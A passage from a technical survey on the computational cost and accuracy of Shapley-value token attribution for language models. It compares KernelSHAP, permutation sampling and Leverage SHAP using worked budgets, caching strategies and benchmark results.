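where T(L) is the time for one forward pass on L tokens and R is the number of passes per evaluation. R is 1 when the program deletes or masks absent tokens, and 20 when it averages over 20 sampled replacements. The final arithmetic takes about mn² operations for KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, mn for the unbiased version and m for permutation sampling.

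### The cost of one forward pass

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. Most of a transformer's layers process each token separately, using about two operations per weight, so a model with P weights needs about 2PL operations for L tokens. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this rule to estimate the computation needed to trace a model's answer back to passages in its prompt. The rule leaves out attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, where the number of operations grows as L².

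We can estimate the sequence length at which attention takes more operations than applying the layer's weights. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, which take about 24d² operations per token to apply. Attention adds about 4Ld operations per token if every token attends to all L tokens, so the two are equal at L = 6d. For the base version of BERT, with d = 768, that is about 4,600 tokens, far beyond its limit of 512. In a model that reads from left to right, each token attends to only half the text on average, so the crossover is at 12d, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. The crossover on real hardware may come earlier or later, because these figures count only arithmetic.

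If every token is a player and the number of evaluations m grows in proportion to the number of players n, the total time grows as L², where L is the sequence length, while the per-token layers dominate, and approaches L³ once attention dominates. Doubling the text then makes the calculation take four to eight times as long. If only part of the input receives credit, the total time grows as n times L. For example, assigning credit only to the words of a 50-word question about a 4,000-token document takes few evaluations, but each one still processes the whole document.

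### Why the number of evaluations grows with n

If the variances of the marginal contributions don't change with sequence length n, permutation sampling with K orderings gives the same standard error at any length. The number of evaluations, K(n−1)+2, then grows linearly with n.

For the regression, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues prove that Leverage SHAP keeps the combined error of all n estimates below ε, with probability at least 1−δ, if m is of the order of

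$$\frac{nM}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+n\log\frac n\delta$$

Here M is the squared error of the linear prediction, summed over all coalitions with suitable weights. If M does not grow much, m again grows roughly in proportion to n, with at most an extra factor of log n for KernelSHAP. M grows at most as fast as log n when v is a probability, but it has no such limit when v is a log-odds.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound with explicit constants for an unbiased estimator that draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)). This is the compromise between kernel and uniform sampling that Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proposed, and it minimises the bound. If v stays between −C and C, the estimator needs at most

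$$\frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

evaluations, where D depends only on n and never exceeds π². For 200 tokens, D is about 8.6. With C = 1, a combined error below 0.1 with 95% probability then takes about 2.5 million evaluations. The bound has to cover the worst possible v, so it is far too pessimistic to serve as a budget. Its growth with n is more useful, since it suggests how to scale a budget that worked on shorter texts.

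All these results assume a fixed absolute error, which may not be accurate enough to rank the tokens. The Shapley values add up to v(all) − v(none), so a typical value shrinks as n grows. For example, if a classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 once more than half of 200 equally important words are present, each word's Shapley value is 0.005. In every ordering, one word receives 1 and the other 199 receive 0, so 25 orderings leave at least 175 words with an estimate of zero. Reducing the standard error to half the Shapley value takes 796 orderings, or 158,406 evaluations. In this example, the number of evaluations for a fixed relative error grows as n², and the total time grows as L³ even without attention. Texts with a few strong words are easier, because the values of those words need not shrink as the text gets longer.

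### A worked budget for 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens

The times below assume that every token is a player, that a pass over 200 tokens takes 17 milliseconds, and that the time per pass grows in proportion to length. The 17-millisecond figure is in line with the average that Yang and colleagues measured for BERT.

| Tokens | One pass | 25 orderings | KernelSHAP, 2,000 evaluations | KernelSHAP, 10n evaluations |
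|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 ms | 477 evaluations, 0.8 s | 3.4 s | 200 evaluations, 0.3 s |
| 200 | 17 ms | 4,977 evaluations, 85 s | 34 s | 2,000 evaluations, 34 s |
| 2,000 | 170 ms | 49,977 evaluations, 2.4 hours | 5.7 minutes | 20,000 evaluations, 57 minutes |

The columns are not equally accurate. With a fixed 2,000 evaluations, KernelSHAP appears to need little compute for long texts because the number of evaluations per token falls from 100 to 1. At 2,000 tokens, the empty and full inputs use two evaluations, which leaves 1,998 equations for 1,999 unknowns, so the regression is underdetermined. With pairing, at most 999 of those equations are independent.

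Attention would increase the running time in the last row. If the 2,000-token pass took 100 times as long as the 200-token pass, instead of ten times, 25 orderings would take almost 24 hours.

Solving the regression adds little to these times. In the largest case, it takes mn², or 80 billion, operations. A processor that performs 100 billion operations per second finishes them in 0.8 seconds, while the forward passes take 57 minutes. Per evaluation, the regression needs about n² operations and the model about 2PL. With n = L = 2,000 and P = 110 million, the number of weights in BERT's base version, the model needs about 110,000 times as many operations as the regression.

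Solving the regression adds noticeably to the running time when the model itself is very fast. A classifier that adds up one stored weight per word needs a few hundred operations for 200 words, while the regression needs 40,000 per evaluation. Memory can also be a problem for very long inputs. With 100,000 players, the matrix Â in KernelSHAP's closed-form solution has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Musco and Witter suggest iterative solvers to reduce the computation, and Li and colleagues designed Adalina to use memory proportional to n.

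Frequent convergence checks can take longer than the solve. Covert and Lee's algorithm for the unbiased version recomputes the uncertainty of every estimate after each draw. As written, each check requires two products of n × n matrices, or about 16 billion multiplications for 2,000 tokens. At the same processor speed, that takes 0.16 seconds, almost as long as the forward pass. Checking once every few hundred draws makes the added time negligible.

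### Running evaluations in batches

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many inputs at once, especially when the inputs are short. Permutation sampling can be run this way because each ordering determines all its coalitions, whatever the model outputs. For a 200-token text, a program can draw all 25 orderings, build the 4,977 inputs, run them in 78 batches of up to 64 and do the subtractions afterwards. Yang and colleagues argue that KernelSHAP is easier to run in parallel, because permutation sampling updates its scores step by step along each ordering. However, running one input at a time is a choice made by whoever wrote the software.

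Batching does not necessarily make KernelSHAP much faster either. In Yang and colleagues' test, 200 evaluations took more than 150 times as long as a single pass, so batching saved less than a quarter of the time needed to run them one by one.

Methods that stop an ordering early, or give more samples to the tokens whose contributions vary most, have to wait for results before choosing what to evaluate next. They can still run a batch of evaluations in each round. Once the processor is fully occupied, larger batches no longer help, and the running time depends on the total number of tokens it has to process.

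### Shorter inputs

Deleting absent tokens shortens the input, but replacing them with placeholders does not. Coalitions contain half the tokens on average under both estimators, so deletion halves the work that grows linearly with length. It reduces attention computation further, because that grows with the square of the length. For 200 tokens, average attention computation falls to about a third with permutation sampling or Leverage SHAP, and to about 42% with KernelSHAP's sampling, which draws nearly complete coalitions more often. Padding will cancel much of this reduction unless each batch contains inputs of similar length.

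Attention masking can save the same running time without moving the remaining tokens closer together. If no other token can attend to a masked token, the program can skip the masked token and keep the original position numbers of the others. This does not change the output as long as the output does not depend directly on the masked positions.

### Reusing the beginning of the text

In a left-to-right model, each token's internal results depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if two inputs begin with the same tokens, the model can store its results for this shared prefix and compute only the rest. BERT cannot do this because each token's results also depend on later tokens.

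How much this saves depends on where two coalitions first differ in reading order. If they differ at d randomly placed positions out of n, the expected length of the shared prefix is

$$\frac{n+1}{d+1}-1=\frac{n-d}{d+1}$$

Consecutive coalitions in an ordering differ by one token, so d = 1 and the shared prefix averages (n−1)/2, almost half the text. Coalitions from earlier in the same ordering differ by that token and others, so they never share a longer prefix. Independent draws share far less. For a 200-token text, the averages are:

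| Inputs compared | Shared prefix, in positions |
|---|---|
| Neighbours in one ordering | 99.5 |
| Two KernelSHAP draws | about 6 |
| Two Leverage SHAP draws | about 1.5 |
| A coalition and its complement | 0 |

Sorting the coalitions or keeping more of them in memory helps regression only a little. For a coalition with a random half of the tokens, the best match among 2,000 others like it shares about 11 leading positions. Software may not be able to reuse the results for even those positions. According to *Fairway* (2026), the serving program vLLM stores results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it also matches.

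If the program replaces absent tokens with placeholders, permutation sampling recomputes about half the text at each step. If the program deletes them instead, permutation sampling recomputes about a quarter of the original number of tokens, compared with half for KernelSHAP. At equal m, permutation sampling could therefore take half as long on a left-to-right model. Leave-one-out attribution allows the same saving because each input differs from the full text at one place. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel calculate that reusing computation halves the arithmetic for leave-one-out attribution, and they measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

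Reuse complicates batching because each step in an ordering needs the stored results of the previous step. Running all 25 orderings in parallel, one step at a time, gives batches of 25 and still lets each ordering reuse its own results. Each ordering should also stay on one machine. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) notes that results in a machine's local cache are available only to requests sent to that machine, although some systems add shared storage.

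Text outside the players can change the comparison. If 1,800 tokens of fixed instructions come before a 200-token review, every coalition shares them, so both estimators avoid nine-tenths of the per-token work. A fixed answer after the prompt reduces the share of work saved, because the model must process the answer again for every coalition. With placeholders and a 200-token prompt, reuse within an ordering saves half of the per-token work if there is no answer, but only a quarter if a 200-token answer follows.

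Some systems also reuse a passage's stored results when different text comes before it. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, found that this largely preserved answer quality for questions about single documents, but had clear limits when the model had to combine documents. Attribution has a more basic problem with this reuse. If the model processed a passage after the word "not", the stored results may still contain information about "not", so reusing them after deleting the word would hide part of its effect.

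Models that process passages separately avoid this problem. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) explained a question-answering model that encodes each retrieved passage on its own. The method encoded all the passages once, then passed different subsets to the part of the model that writes the answer. Together with larger batches and more efficient attention, this reduced the time for passage-level explanations from several minutes to less than ten seconds.

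They also reduced the time spent generating an answer for each coalition. Similar prompts often produce the same answer, so their program keeps a tree of the answers seen so far and checks in one pass whether the model would write one of them. It generates an answer token by token only when this check fails.

### Using fewer players

All the savings so far leave the Shapley values unchanged, apart from small rounding differences, for a given way of removing tokens. Reducing the number of players can save much more, but it usually changes the quantity being estimated. The altered "not very good" example, in which the full phrase scores 2, shows by how much:

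| Quantity | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the words | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| "Not very" as one player | −1 for both together | | 3 | 2 |
| Owen values, with "not very" as a group | −2.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Myerson values, the basis of C-Shapley | −1.33 | 0.17 | 3.17 | 2 |

Using whole words instead of tokens as the players reduces n slightly, and using phrases or sentences reduces it a lot. If a 2,000-token text has 100 sentences, 25 orderings of the sentences take 2,477 evaluations, or 7 minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for 25 orderings of the tokens.

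The result is the Shapley value of each sentence when its words always appear together. It equals the sum of the words' own Shapley values if words interact only in pairs, because both calculations give each sentence half of any interaction with another. The two can differ when three or more words interact. In the example, "not" and "very" each receive 1 from the three-way interaction of 3 when they are separate players, but only 1.5 in total when they form one player.

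Liu, Kandpal and Raffel provide some evidence that effects add up well at the paragraph level. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's leave-one-out score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But leave-one-out scores are weak evidence of how text affects the model when most of it is missing, and a few highly relevant paragraphs could account for much of the correlation.

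Large units are almost unavoidable when each evaluation takes a lot of computation. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study instruction files for AI agents, where one evaluation means running an agent on a set of tasks. They treat whole instruction steps as the players and keep closely connected text in one step. They store every result, so they can compare a new coalition with each stored coalition that differs by one step and get a marginal contribution from each comparison. Their method then chooses coalitions that add information where contributions vary most or have few samples. They describe the estimates as biased and intend them for ranking steps.

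**Hierarchies.** Owen values score individual words in a grouping by averaging their marginal contributions over only those orderings in which the members of each group join one after another. In the example, "good" can come before or after "not very", but never between them. The members' values add up to the Shapley value of their group, here −1.

The SHAP library's partition explainer computes Owen values over a tree that repeatedly splits a text into smaller groups. In a balanced binary tree with n tokens, each token has log₂ n sibling groups on its path to the root. Each sibling group joins either entirely before the token or entirely after it, so only n different coalitions can precede the token. Counting the overlaps between tokens gives

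$$m=\frac{2n^2+4}{3}$$

evaluations for exact Owen values, or 172 for 16 tokens and 43,692 for 256. Beyond about 40 tokens, this is more than 25 random orderings would take. A long text therefore needs a limit on how many groups the program splits. With such a limit, equal scores across a span may mean only that the program never separated its tokens.

Enouen and colleagues score passages first, then sentences within the important passages, and finally words within the important sentences. For ten documents and 100 orderings, ordinary permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question. This hierarchy and the tree of earlier answers together reduced the time to about an hour. Their score counts only increases in an answer's probability when a passage, sentence or word is added, so it differs from an ordinary Shapley value even before they discard anything.

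For a 2,000-token input, scoring 100 sentences and then the 200 tokens in the ten best sentences takes 2,477 + 4,977 = 7,454 evaluations, or 21 minutes. Deleting the other 90 sentences before the second stage makes its passes ten times shorter and cuts the total to about 8 minutes, but the token scores then describe the shortened text. Keeping those 90 sentences permanently in place gives yet another quantity, because ordinary Shapley values also average over inputs where some of them are absent. Treating each of them as a single player comes closer to the original question but takes 2,250 more evaluations.

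**Pruning old steps.** TimeSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP for sequences of events, groups events by age. It splits the sequence into an older and a more recent part and calculates the older part's Shapley value in a game with just these two players:

$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)+v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\bigr]$$

One pruning method splits the sequence into a recent part and an older part, then moves the boundary back in time until the older part's Shapley value is close to zero. It then treats everything before the boundary as one player. Each new boundary takes two model evaluations. The method suits models that rely mostly on recent events, such as the latest transactions in an account, but saves little on a prompt whose first sentence contains the main instruction. Any pruning by group score can also discard opposing effects, because two early sentences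 worth +2 and −2 would together score about zero.

A smaller model can do the pruning instead. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the text spans, and its top ten included 85% of the spans that had unusually high leave-one-out scores in the 70-billion-parameter model. The large model then only has to score the spans that are kept.

In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) assume that distant words have little effect on one another. L-Shapley computes each word's exact Shapley value within a window containing the word and its k neighbours on each side, with all other words removed. Because neighbouring windows overlap, this takes about 4ᵏn evaluations, which is 4n for k = 1 and 16n for k = 2.

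In the example, the window for "not" contains only "very", so L-Shapley with k = 1 misses the effect of "not" on "good". It gives the three words a total of 4 instead of 2. But L-Shapley is fast on long texts. If the program deletes absent words, no input has more than 2k+1 words, so the total time grows only in proportion to L.

C-Shapley considers only unbroken stretches of text within the window. The marginal contribution of a word to a stretch of u words, including the word itself, has the weight

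$$\frac{2}{u(u+1)(u+2)}$$

if there is more text on both sides. The number of evaluations grows as k²n. With no limit on distance, the method calculates the Myerson value, which is the Shapley value of a game that adds up the effects of separate stretches. In that game, "not" and "good" without "very" score −1 + 3 = 2, although the classifier gives them −2. "Very" therefore receives credit or blame for connecting its neighbours, and its value falls from 1.5 to 0.17.

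Chen, Song and colleagues prove that both methods come close to the Shapley value if a word is nearly independent of distant words once its neighbours are known. This must hold both when the model's output is known and when it is not. In the proof, they fill in absent words based on the words still present, but in their experiments they used padding, so the guarantee does not apply directly to the experimental results.

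Each method used 4n evaluations and was scored by how far the predicted class's log-odds fell after masking the top-ranked words. L-Shapley did best on film reviews with a simple convolutional network, which detects short phrases. On news articles, both local methods, L-Shapley and C-Shapley, beat KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. C-Shapley did best by a wide margin on questions and answers with a recurrent network, where L-Shapley with one neighbour did poorly.

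These results support local methods when the budget is very small and short phrases drive the prediction. They do not measure how close the scores are to Shapley values, and transformers can connect words across a whole document. Doubling k for a few texts is a practical test. If the scores change noticeably, the smaller window is missing interactions, but stable scores cannot rule out effects from beyond the larger window.

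## How accurate each estimator is for the same number of evaluations

Comparisons of permutation sampling and KernelSHAP often state each estimator's budget in "samples", which means something different for each. A KernelSHAP sample is one coalition and takes one evaluation, while a permutation sample is a whole ordering and takes n−1 evaluations for a text of n tokens. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, recommends 25 samples for permutation sampling. For a 50-token text, that takes 1,227 evaluations, while 25 KernelSHAP samples take 27. Both totals include the empty and full inputs.

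Which estimator is more accurate can depend on whether they are compared per sample or per evaluation. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich compare the paired versions of permutation sampling and KernelSHAP on a ten-player game whose value is the exponential of a sum of random player effects. For the same number of samples, permutation sampling has clearly smaller errors. But they count 20 evaluations for an ordering and its reverse, and only 2 for a coalition and its complement. After they adjust for the number of evaluations, KernelSHAP is more accurate. With four players, the errors per sample are about equal, which again favours KernelSHAP per evaluation.

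### Rank stability in a study of BERT

The best-known comparison on text is by Yang and colleagues, who used Captum to explain two BERT classifiers. One labels Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The other, trained on the MNLI data set, judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran each estimator five times with different random seeds on 500 texts from each data set. They measured rank stability as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They also counted how many of the top five tokens each pair of runs shared.

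| Estimator | Yelp: stability | Top five shared | Seconds per text | MNLI: stability | Top five shared | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |

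With 25 samples each, permutation sampling has a stability of 0.84 and KernelSHAP 0.04, but which method is more stable for equal running time depends on the data set. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples is as stable as permutation sampling with 25 orderings and takes 30% less time. On Yelp, it takes a third less time but is much less stable. If the noise variance keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of samples, KernelSHAP would reach a stability of about 0.72 on Yelp and 0.82 on MNLI in the time that 25 orderings take. Permutation sampling would then be more stable on Yelp, and KernelSHAP on MNLI.

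Scores can differ little between runs even when the rankings are unstable. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between KernelSHAP runs rounded to 0.00 with 25 samples, even though the rankings were almost random. It was 0.82 with 200 samples and 0.01 with 8,000. This is probably because a regression with very few equations divides the total among all the tokens in small amounts, so the scores and the differences between them are all close to zero.

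### Did padding count as players?

The times also allow an estimate of how many evaluations the 25 orderings took. On Yelp, KernelSHAP needed 15 to 17 milliseconds per evaluation in its two largest runs. At that rate, 184 seconds is enough for 11,000 to 12,000 evaluations. Dividing by the 25 orderings gives 440 to 480 players per text. The same calculation for MNLI gives 11,400 to 12,600 evaluations and 460 to 500 players.

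The similarity of those numbers is suspicious because the MNLI texts are much shorter. The overlap between top-ten lists gives a rough estimate of the text lengths. Two random lists of ten tokens from a text of n tokens share 100/n tokens on average. KernelSHAP's rankings with 25 samples are nearly random, and they shared 1.45 of ten tokens on Yelp and 3.41 on MNLI. That corresponds to texts of about 70 and 30 tokens, though this kind of average gives more weight to shorter texts.

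BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and programs often pad every input to a fixed length. The most likely explanation for the timings is that the padding counted as players, but this is an inference. Yang and colleagues state that they replaced absent tokens with padding, but not whether the padding at the end of a text received its own scores. The inference also assumes that an evaluation takes about as long under both estimators. If the padding had not counted, however, 25 orderings of a 40-token MNLI example would have taken 977 evaluations, and each would have had to last 131 milliseconds, roughly twelve times as long as with KernelSHAP.

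If the inference is right, it changes how we should read the table, because padding affects the two estimators very differently.

Replacing a padding token with a padding token doesn't change the input, so padding contributes zero in every ordering and permutation sampling gives it a score of exactly zero. For a 40-token text padded to 512 tokens, the 25 orderings take 12,777 evaluations. Skipping the padding would give the real tokens the same scores after 977 evaluations, in about 11 seconds instead of 128.

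KernelSHAP would have to fit 512 coefficients, which takes at least 511 independent equations, so its runs with 25 and 200 samples would be underdetermined whatever the text's length. With 8,000 samples the coefficients are usually determined, but the padding positions receive small nonzero scores, as the ignored word "film" did earlier. Those scores probably did not enter the rankings, because random top-ten lists drawn from 512 positions would have shared only 0.2 tokens on average. For a 40-token text, about 38% of the sampled coalitions would contain all or none of the real tokens, which does not help to tell those tokens apart. Leaving out the padding would therefore save KernelSHAP perhaps a third of its evaluations, while permutation sampling would save more than nine-tenths.

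On this reading, permutation sampling could have reached a stability of 0.75 on MNLI with about 1,000 evaluations, while KernelSHAP needed several thousand to reach 0.76. Permutation sampling would then have a clear advantage, at least over the version of KernelSHAP that Yang and colleagues describe, which does not use complements.

The padding would also affect the worked budget for 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens, which assumed that a 200-token pass takes 17 milliseconds. If 17 milliseconds was the time for a 512-token pass, the budget overstates the running times on this kind of hardware.

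### Twenty-five orderings as the reference

Stability is not accuracy, since an estimator can give the same wrong answer every time. To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues needed reference values. Exact ones were out of reach, so they used 25 orderings, and later trained a second model to predict these scores directly. Their comparison gives the following rank correlations with the reference:

| Estimator | MNLI | Yelp |
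|---|---|---|
| 2 orderings | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 5 orderings | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 25 orderings, compared across runs | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The reference used to judge KernelSHAP comes from its competitor, sampling orderings. Both methods estimate the same values, so this is a problem only because the reference is noisy. On MNLI, the estimates from two sets of 25 orderings have a correlation of just 0.75, so even the exact Shapley values would probably have a correlation of only about 0.87 with either set.

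A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between two measurements by the square root of the product of their stabilities. It was designed for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks. For KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, the corrected correlation is 0.98 on MNLI and 0.96 on Yelp, so the two estimators produce nearly the same ranking apart from noise.

With 200 samples, the corrected values are only about 0.82 and 0.65, a gap that noise alone does not explain. KernelSHAP's rankings seem to differ systematically with this many samples, as we would expect if the software had to choose among many solutions that fit the sampled coalitions equally well.

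The rows for small numbers of orderings are useful for anyone who can run only a few evaluations. Without padding, five orderings of a 40-token text take 197 evaluations. On MNLI, estimates from five orderings had a correlation of 0.55 with the reference, compared with 0.35 for estimates from 200 KernelSHAP samples.

### Benchmarks with exact values

Fumagalli and colleagues used only games whose exact Shapley values they could compute, so the reference values have no sampling noise. For text, they explained DistilBERT's sentiment scores for 14-token excerpts from film reviews and evaluated all 16,384 coalitions. The other games come from an image classifier and six tree models. Each result below is a mean squared error over 30 predictions, with roughly 100 evaluations per player. "Sample reuse" is the basic version, which for Shapley values is the same as unbiased KernelSHAP.

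| Game | Players | Evaluations | Sample reuse | SVARM | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00075 | 0.00037 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 |
| House prices | 15 | 1,722 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.0053 | 0.00034 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000057 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 30 | 2,281 | 0.022 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 |
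| Synthetic, independent | 60 | 5,521 | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.00013 | 0.000026 |
| Synthetic, correlated | 60 | 5,521 | 0.0021 | 0.00097 | 0.00014 | 0.000025 |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 11,126 | 36 | 15 | 2.7 | 0.75 |

The outputs have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Leverage SHAP has the smallest error in every row. Permutation sampling's error is 8 times as large on the film reviews and between 3 and 16 times as large on the other games. To match Leverage SHAP on the reviews, permutation sampling would need about eight times as many evaluations, or 11,600, and it would be simpler to evaluate all 16,384 coalitions and get the exact values.

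The mean error can mislead on the crime data because a few predictions are much harder to explain than the rest. Permutation sampling has a mean error of 2.7 but a median of 1.2, and Leverage SHAP has a mean of 0.75 but a median of 0.27.

SVARM has a smaller error than permutation sampling on the two neural networks, but its error is 6 to 32 times as large on the six tree models. In a tree model with dozens of features, most contributions are small and vary little compared with the output, which favours permutation sampling. In DistilBERT, contributions apparently depend more on which other words are present, as we would expect from its stronger interactions among many tokens.

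Musco and Witter found a smaller gap between permutation sampling and Leverage SHAP. They tested the SHAP library's permutation explainer, which runs every ordering forwards and backwards, at 10n evaluations. For 60 features, that is enough for only five orderings and their reverses. On their four largest data sets, the mean squared errors, relative to the sum of squared Shapley values, were:

| Data set | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, SHAP library | Permutation, with reverses | Leverage SHAP |
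|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0119 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0053 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0291 | 0.0139 |

Permutation sampling is about as accurate here as the library's KernelSHAP, slightly better on NHANES and slightly worse on Communities. Leverage SHAP has about half of permutation sampling's error on three data sets, but its error is barely lower on NHANES, where permutation sampling has the lower first quartile. On three smaller data sets, with 8 to 12 features, Leverage SHAP's error is 3 to 5 times smaller.

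The error in the unpaired KernelSHAP column is 4 to 9.5 times that of permutation sampling with reverses. So regression is more accurate only if it pairs each coalition with its complement, and pairing can matter more than the choice between regression and permutation sampling. This helps reconcile these benchmarks with the BERT study, in which KernelSHAP drew its coalitions independently.

Pairing may also explain part of the larger gaps that Fumagalli and colleagues found. On the same four data sets, permutation sampling's error was 3.6 to 5.6 times Leverage SHAP's in their test, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 times in Musco and Witter's. The budgets and trained models also differed. But for permutation sampling, Fumagalli and colleagues cite the original 2009 method, which draws independent orderings. If they ran it without pairing each ordering with its reverse, their comparison favours Leverage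 SHAP.

### Why regression usually has the smaller error

Regression uses each evaluation for every token, but its error depends on the misfit, the part of the output that a sum of token scores cannot predict. If the misfit is about equally large for all coalitions, the large-sample result of Liu and colleagues gives the same simple formula for KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, which we can compare with the one for permutation sampling:

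$$\text{permutation: }\;\frac{(n-1)\,\sigma_i^2}{m}\qquad\qquad \text{regression: }\;\frac{2H_{n-1}\,\rho^2}{m}$$

Here σᵢ² is the variance of token i's marginal contribution, ρ² is the mean squared misfit and H is the harmonic sum from SVARM's error bound. For 50 tokens, the factors are 49 and 9, so regression is more accurate for token i when σᵢ² is more than about 18% of ρ². For 500 tokens, that threshold is below 3%.

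Pairing leaves the thresholds unchanged because it doubles both formulas. In the paired formulas, σᵢ² is the variance of the average over an ordering and its reverse, and ρ² includes only the odd part of the misfit.

The formulas are approximations for large samples. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, they are accurate once m is of the order of n log²n for Leverage SHAP and n log⁴n for KernelSHAP. With fewer evaluations, and certainly when m is close to n, a regression's error can be far larger than the formula gives.

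Regression has a further advantage when a language model samples its output at random, which makes v(S) noisy. If the noise is independent across evaluations, a marginal contribution has twice the noise variance of a single evaluation, because it is the difference between two evaluations. With 50 tokens, this noise adds about 11 times as much variance to permutation sampling's estimates as to those of a regression with the same number of evaluations.

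### When permutation sampling is the better choice

The threshold applies to each token separately, so the better estimator for one word can be the worse one for its neighbour. Take a 50-word text in which the output is 1 if a certain three-word phrase is complete and 0 otherwise. Each word of the phrase has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the other 47 words have zero. With 1,000 evaluations and pairing, the typical errors are:

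| | Words in the phrase | Other 47 words | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.07 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Either method would find the phrase. Leverage SHAP has the smaller total error and is much more precise about the words in the phrase. Permutation sampling is exact for the other 47 words, so it would give them all the same value, whereas Leverage SHAP would rank them in a random order.

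In real texts, most words have small but nonzero effects, and a similar pattern appears in the BERT study. On Yelp, two KernelSHAP runs with 8,000 samples shared more of their top five tokens than two runs with 25 orderings (3.73 versus 3.41). But KernelSHAP's rankings of the whole text were much less stable (0.63 versus 0.84). On MNLI, the stabilities were nearly equal, and KernelSHAP again had the better agreement on the top five. A rank correlation over the whole text gives a lot of weight to the many words in the middle of the ranking, whereas squared error and top-five overlap depend mainly on a few strong words. Either family can therefore look better when a comparison reports only one of these measures. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares the two estimators across random seeds using the distance between the scores, the overlap of the top three features, and a ranking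 measure that gives most weight to the top.

Permutation sampling can also do far better than KernelSHAP when the value function's structure makes marginal contributions quick to compute. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) studies such a case, in which the players are training examples and the model predicts from the most similar ones. The experiments give each estimator the same computing time, rather than the same number of evaluations, and test whether the scores identify training examples with altered target values. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the exact values score 0.963, permutation sampling 0.962 and KernelSHAP 0.655. KernelSHAP scores lower partly because it gets a single output from each sampled set, while Owen sampling, a related method, can get every example's marginal contribution from the same set. A transformer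 offers no such shortcut, so the result does not carry over to token attributions.

### Longer texts

The evidence is weaker for longer texts. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators against exact values on a real language model, but with only 14 tokens. Their games with 60 to 101 players all use tree models. Yang and colleagues explained whole reviews, but with noisy reference values, unpaired coalitions and probably hundreds of padding tokens counted as players.

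*QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests both estimators on four text collections, using a type of classifier whose Shapley values an efficient algorithm can calculate to high precision. In a typical text, KernelSHAP's largest error was 10 to 43% of the largest attribution, depending on the collection. For SamplingSHAP, which averages sampled marginal contributions, it was 16 to 84%. Regression was again more accurate, but errors this large can change the ranking of all but the strongest words. The experiment left out IMDB film reviews because they are so long that both estimators would have needed far more than 1,000 samples per text. The classifiers were not neural networks, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the errors to expect with BERT.

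Yang and colleagues found that rank stability had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as texts grew longer. They attribute this to single words and short phrases that can decide a label, because a longer text has more such phrases than a fixed number of samples can cover. Consistent with this, KernelSHAP with 100 samples had a correlation of 0.46 with the 25-ordering reference on short film-review sentences from the SST-2 data set, compared with 0.24 for 200 samples on the longer Yelp reviews.

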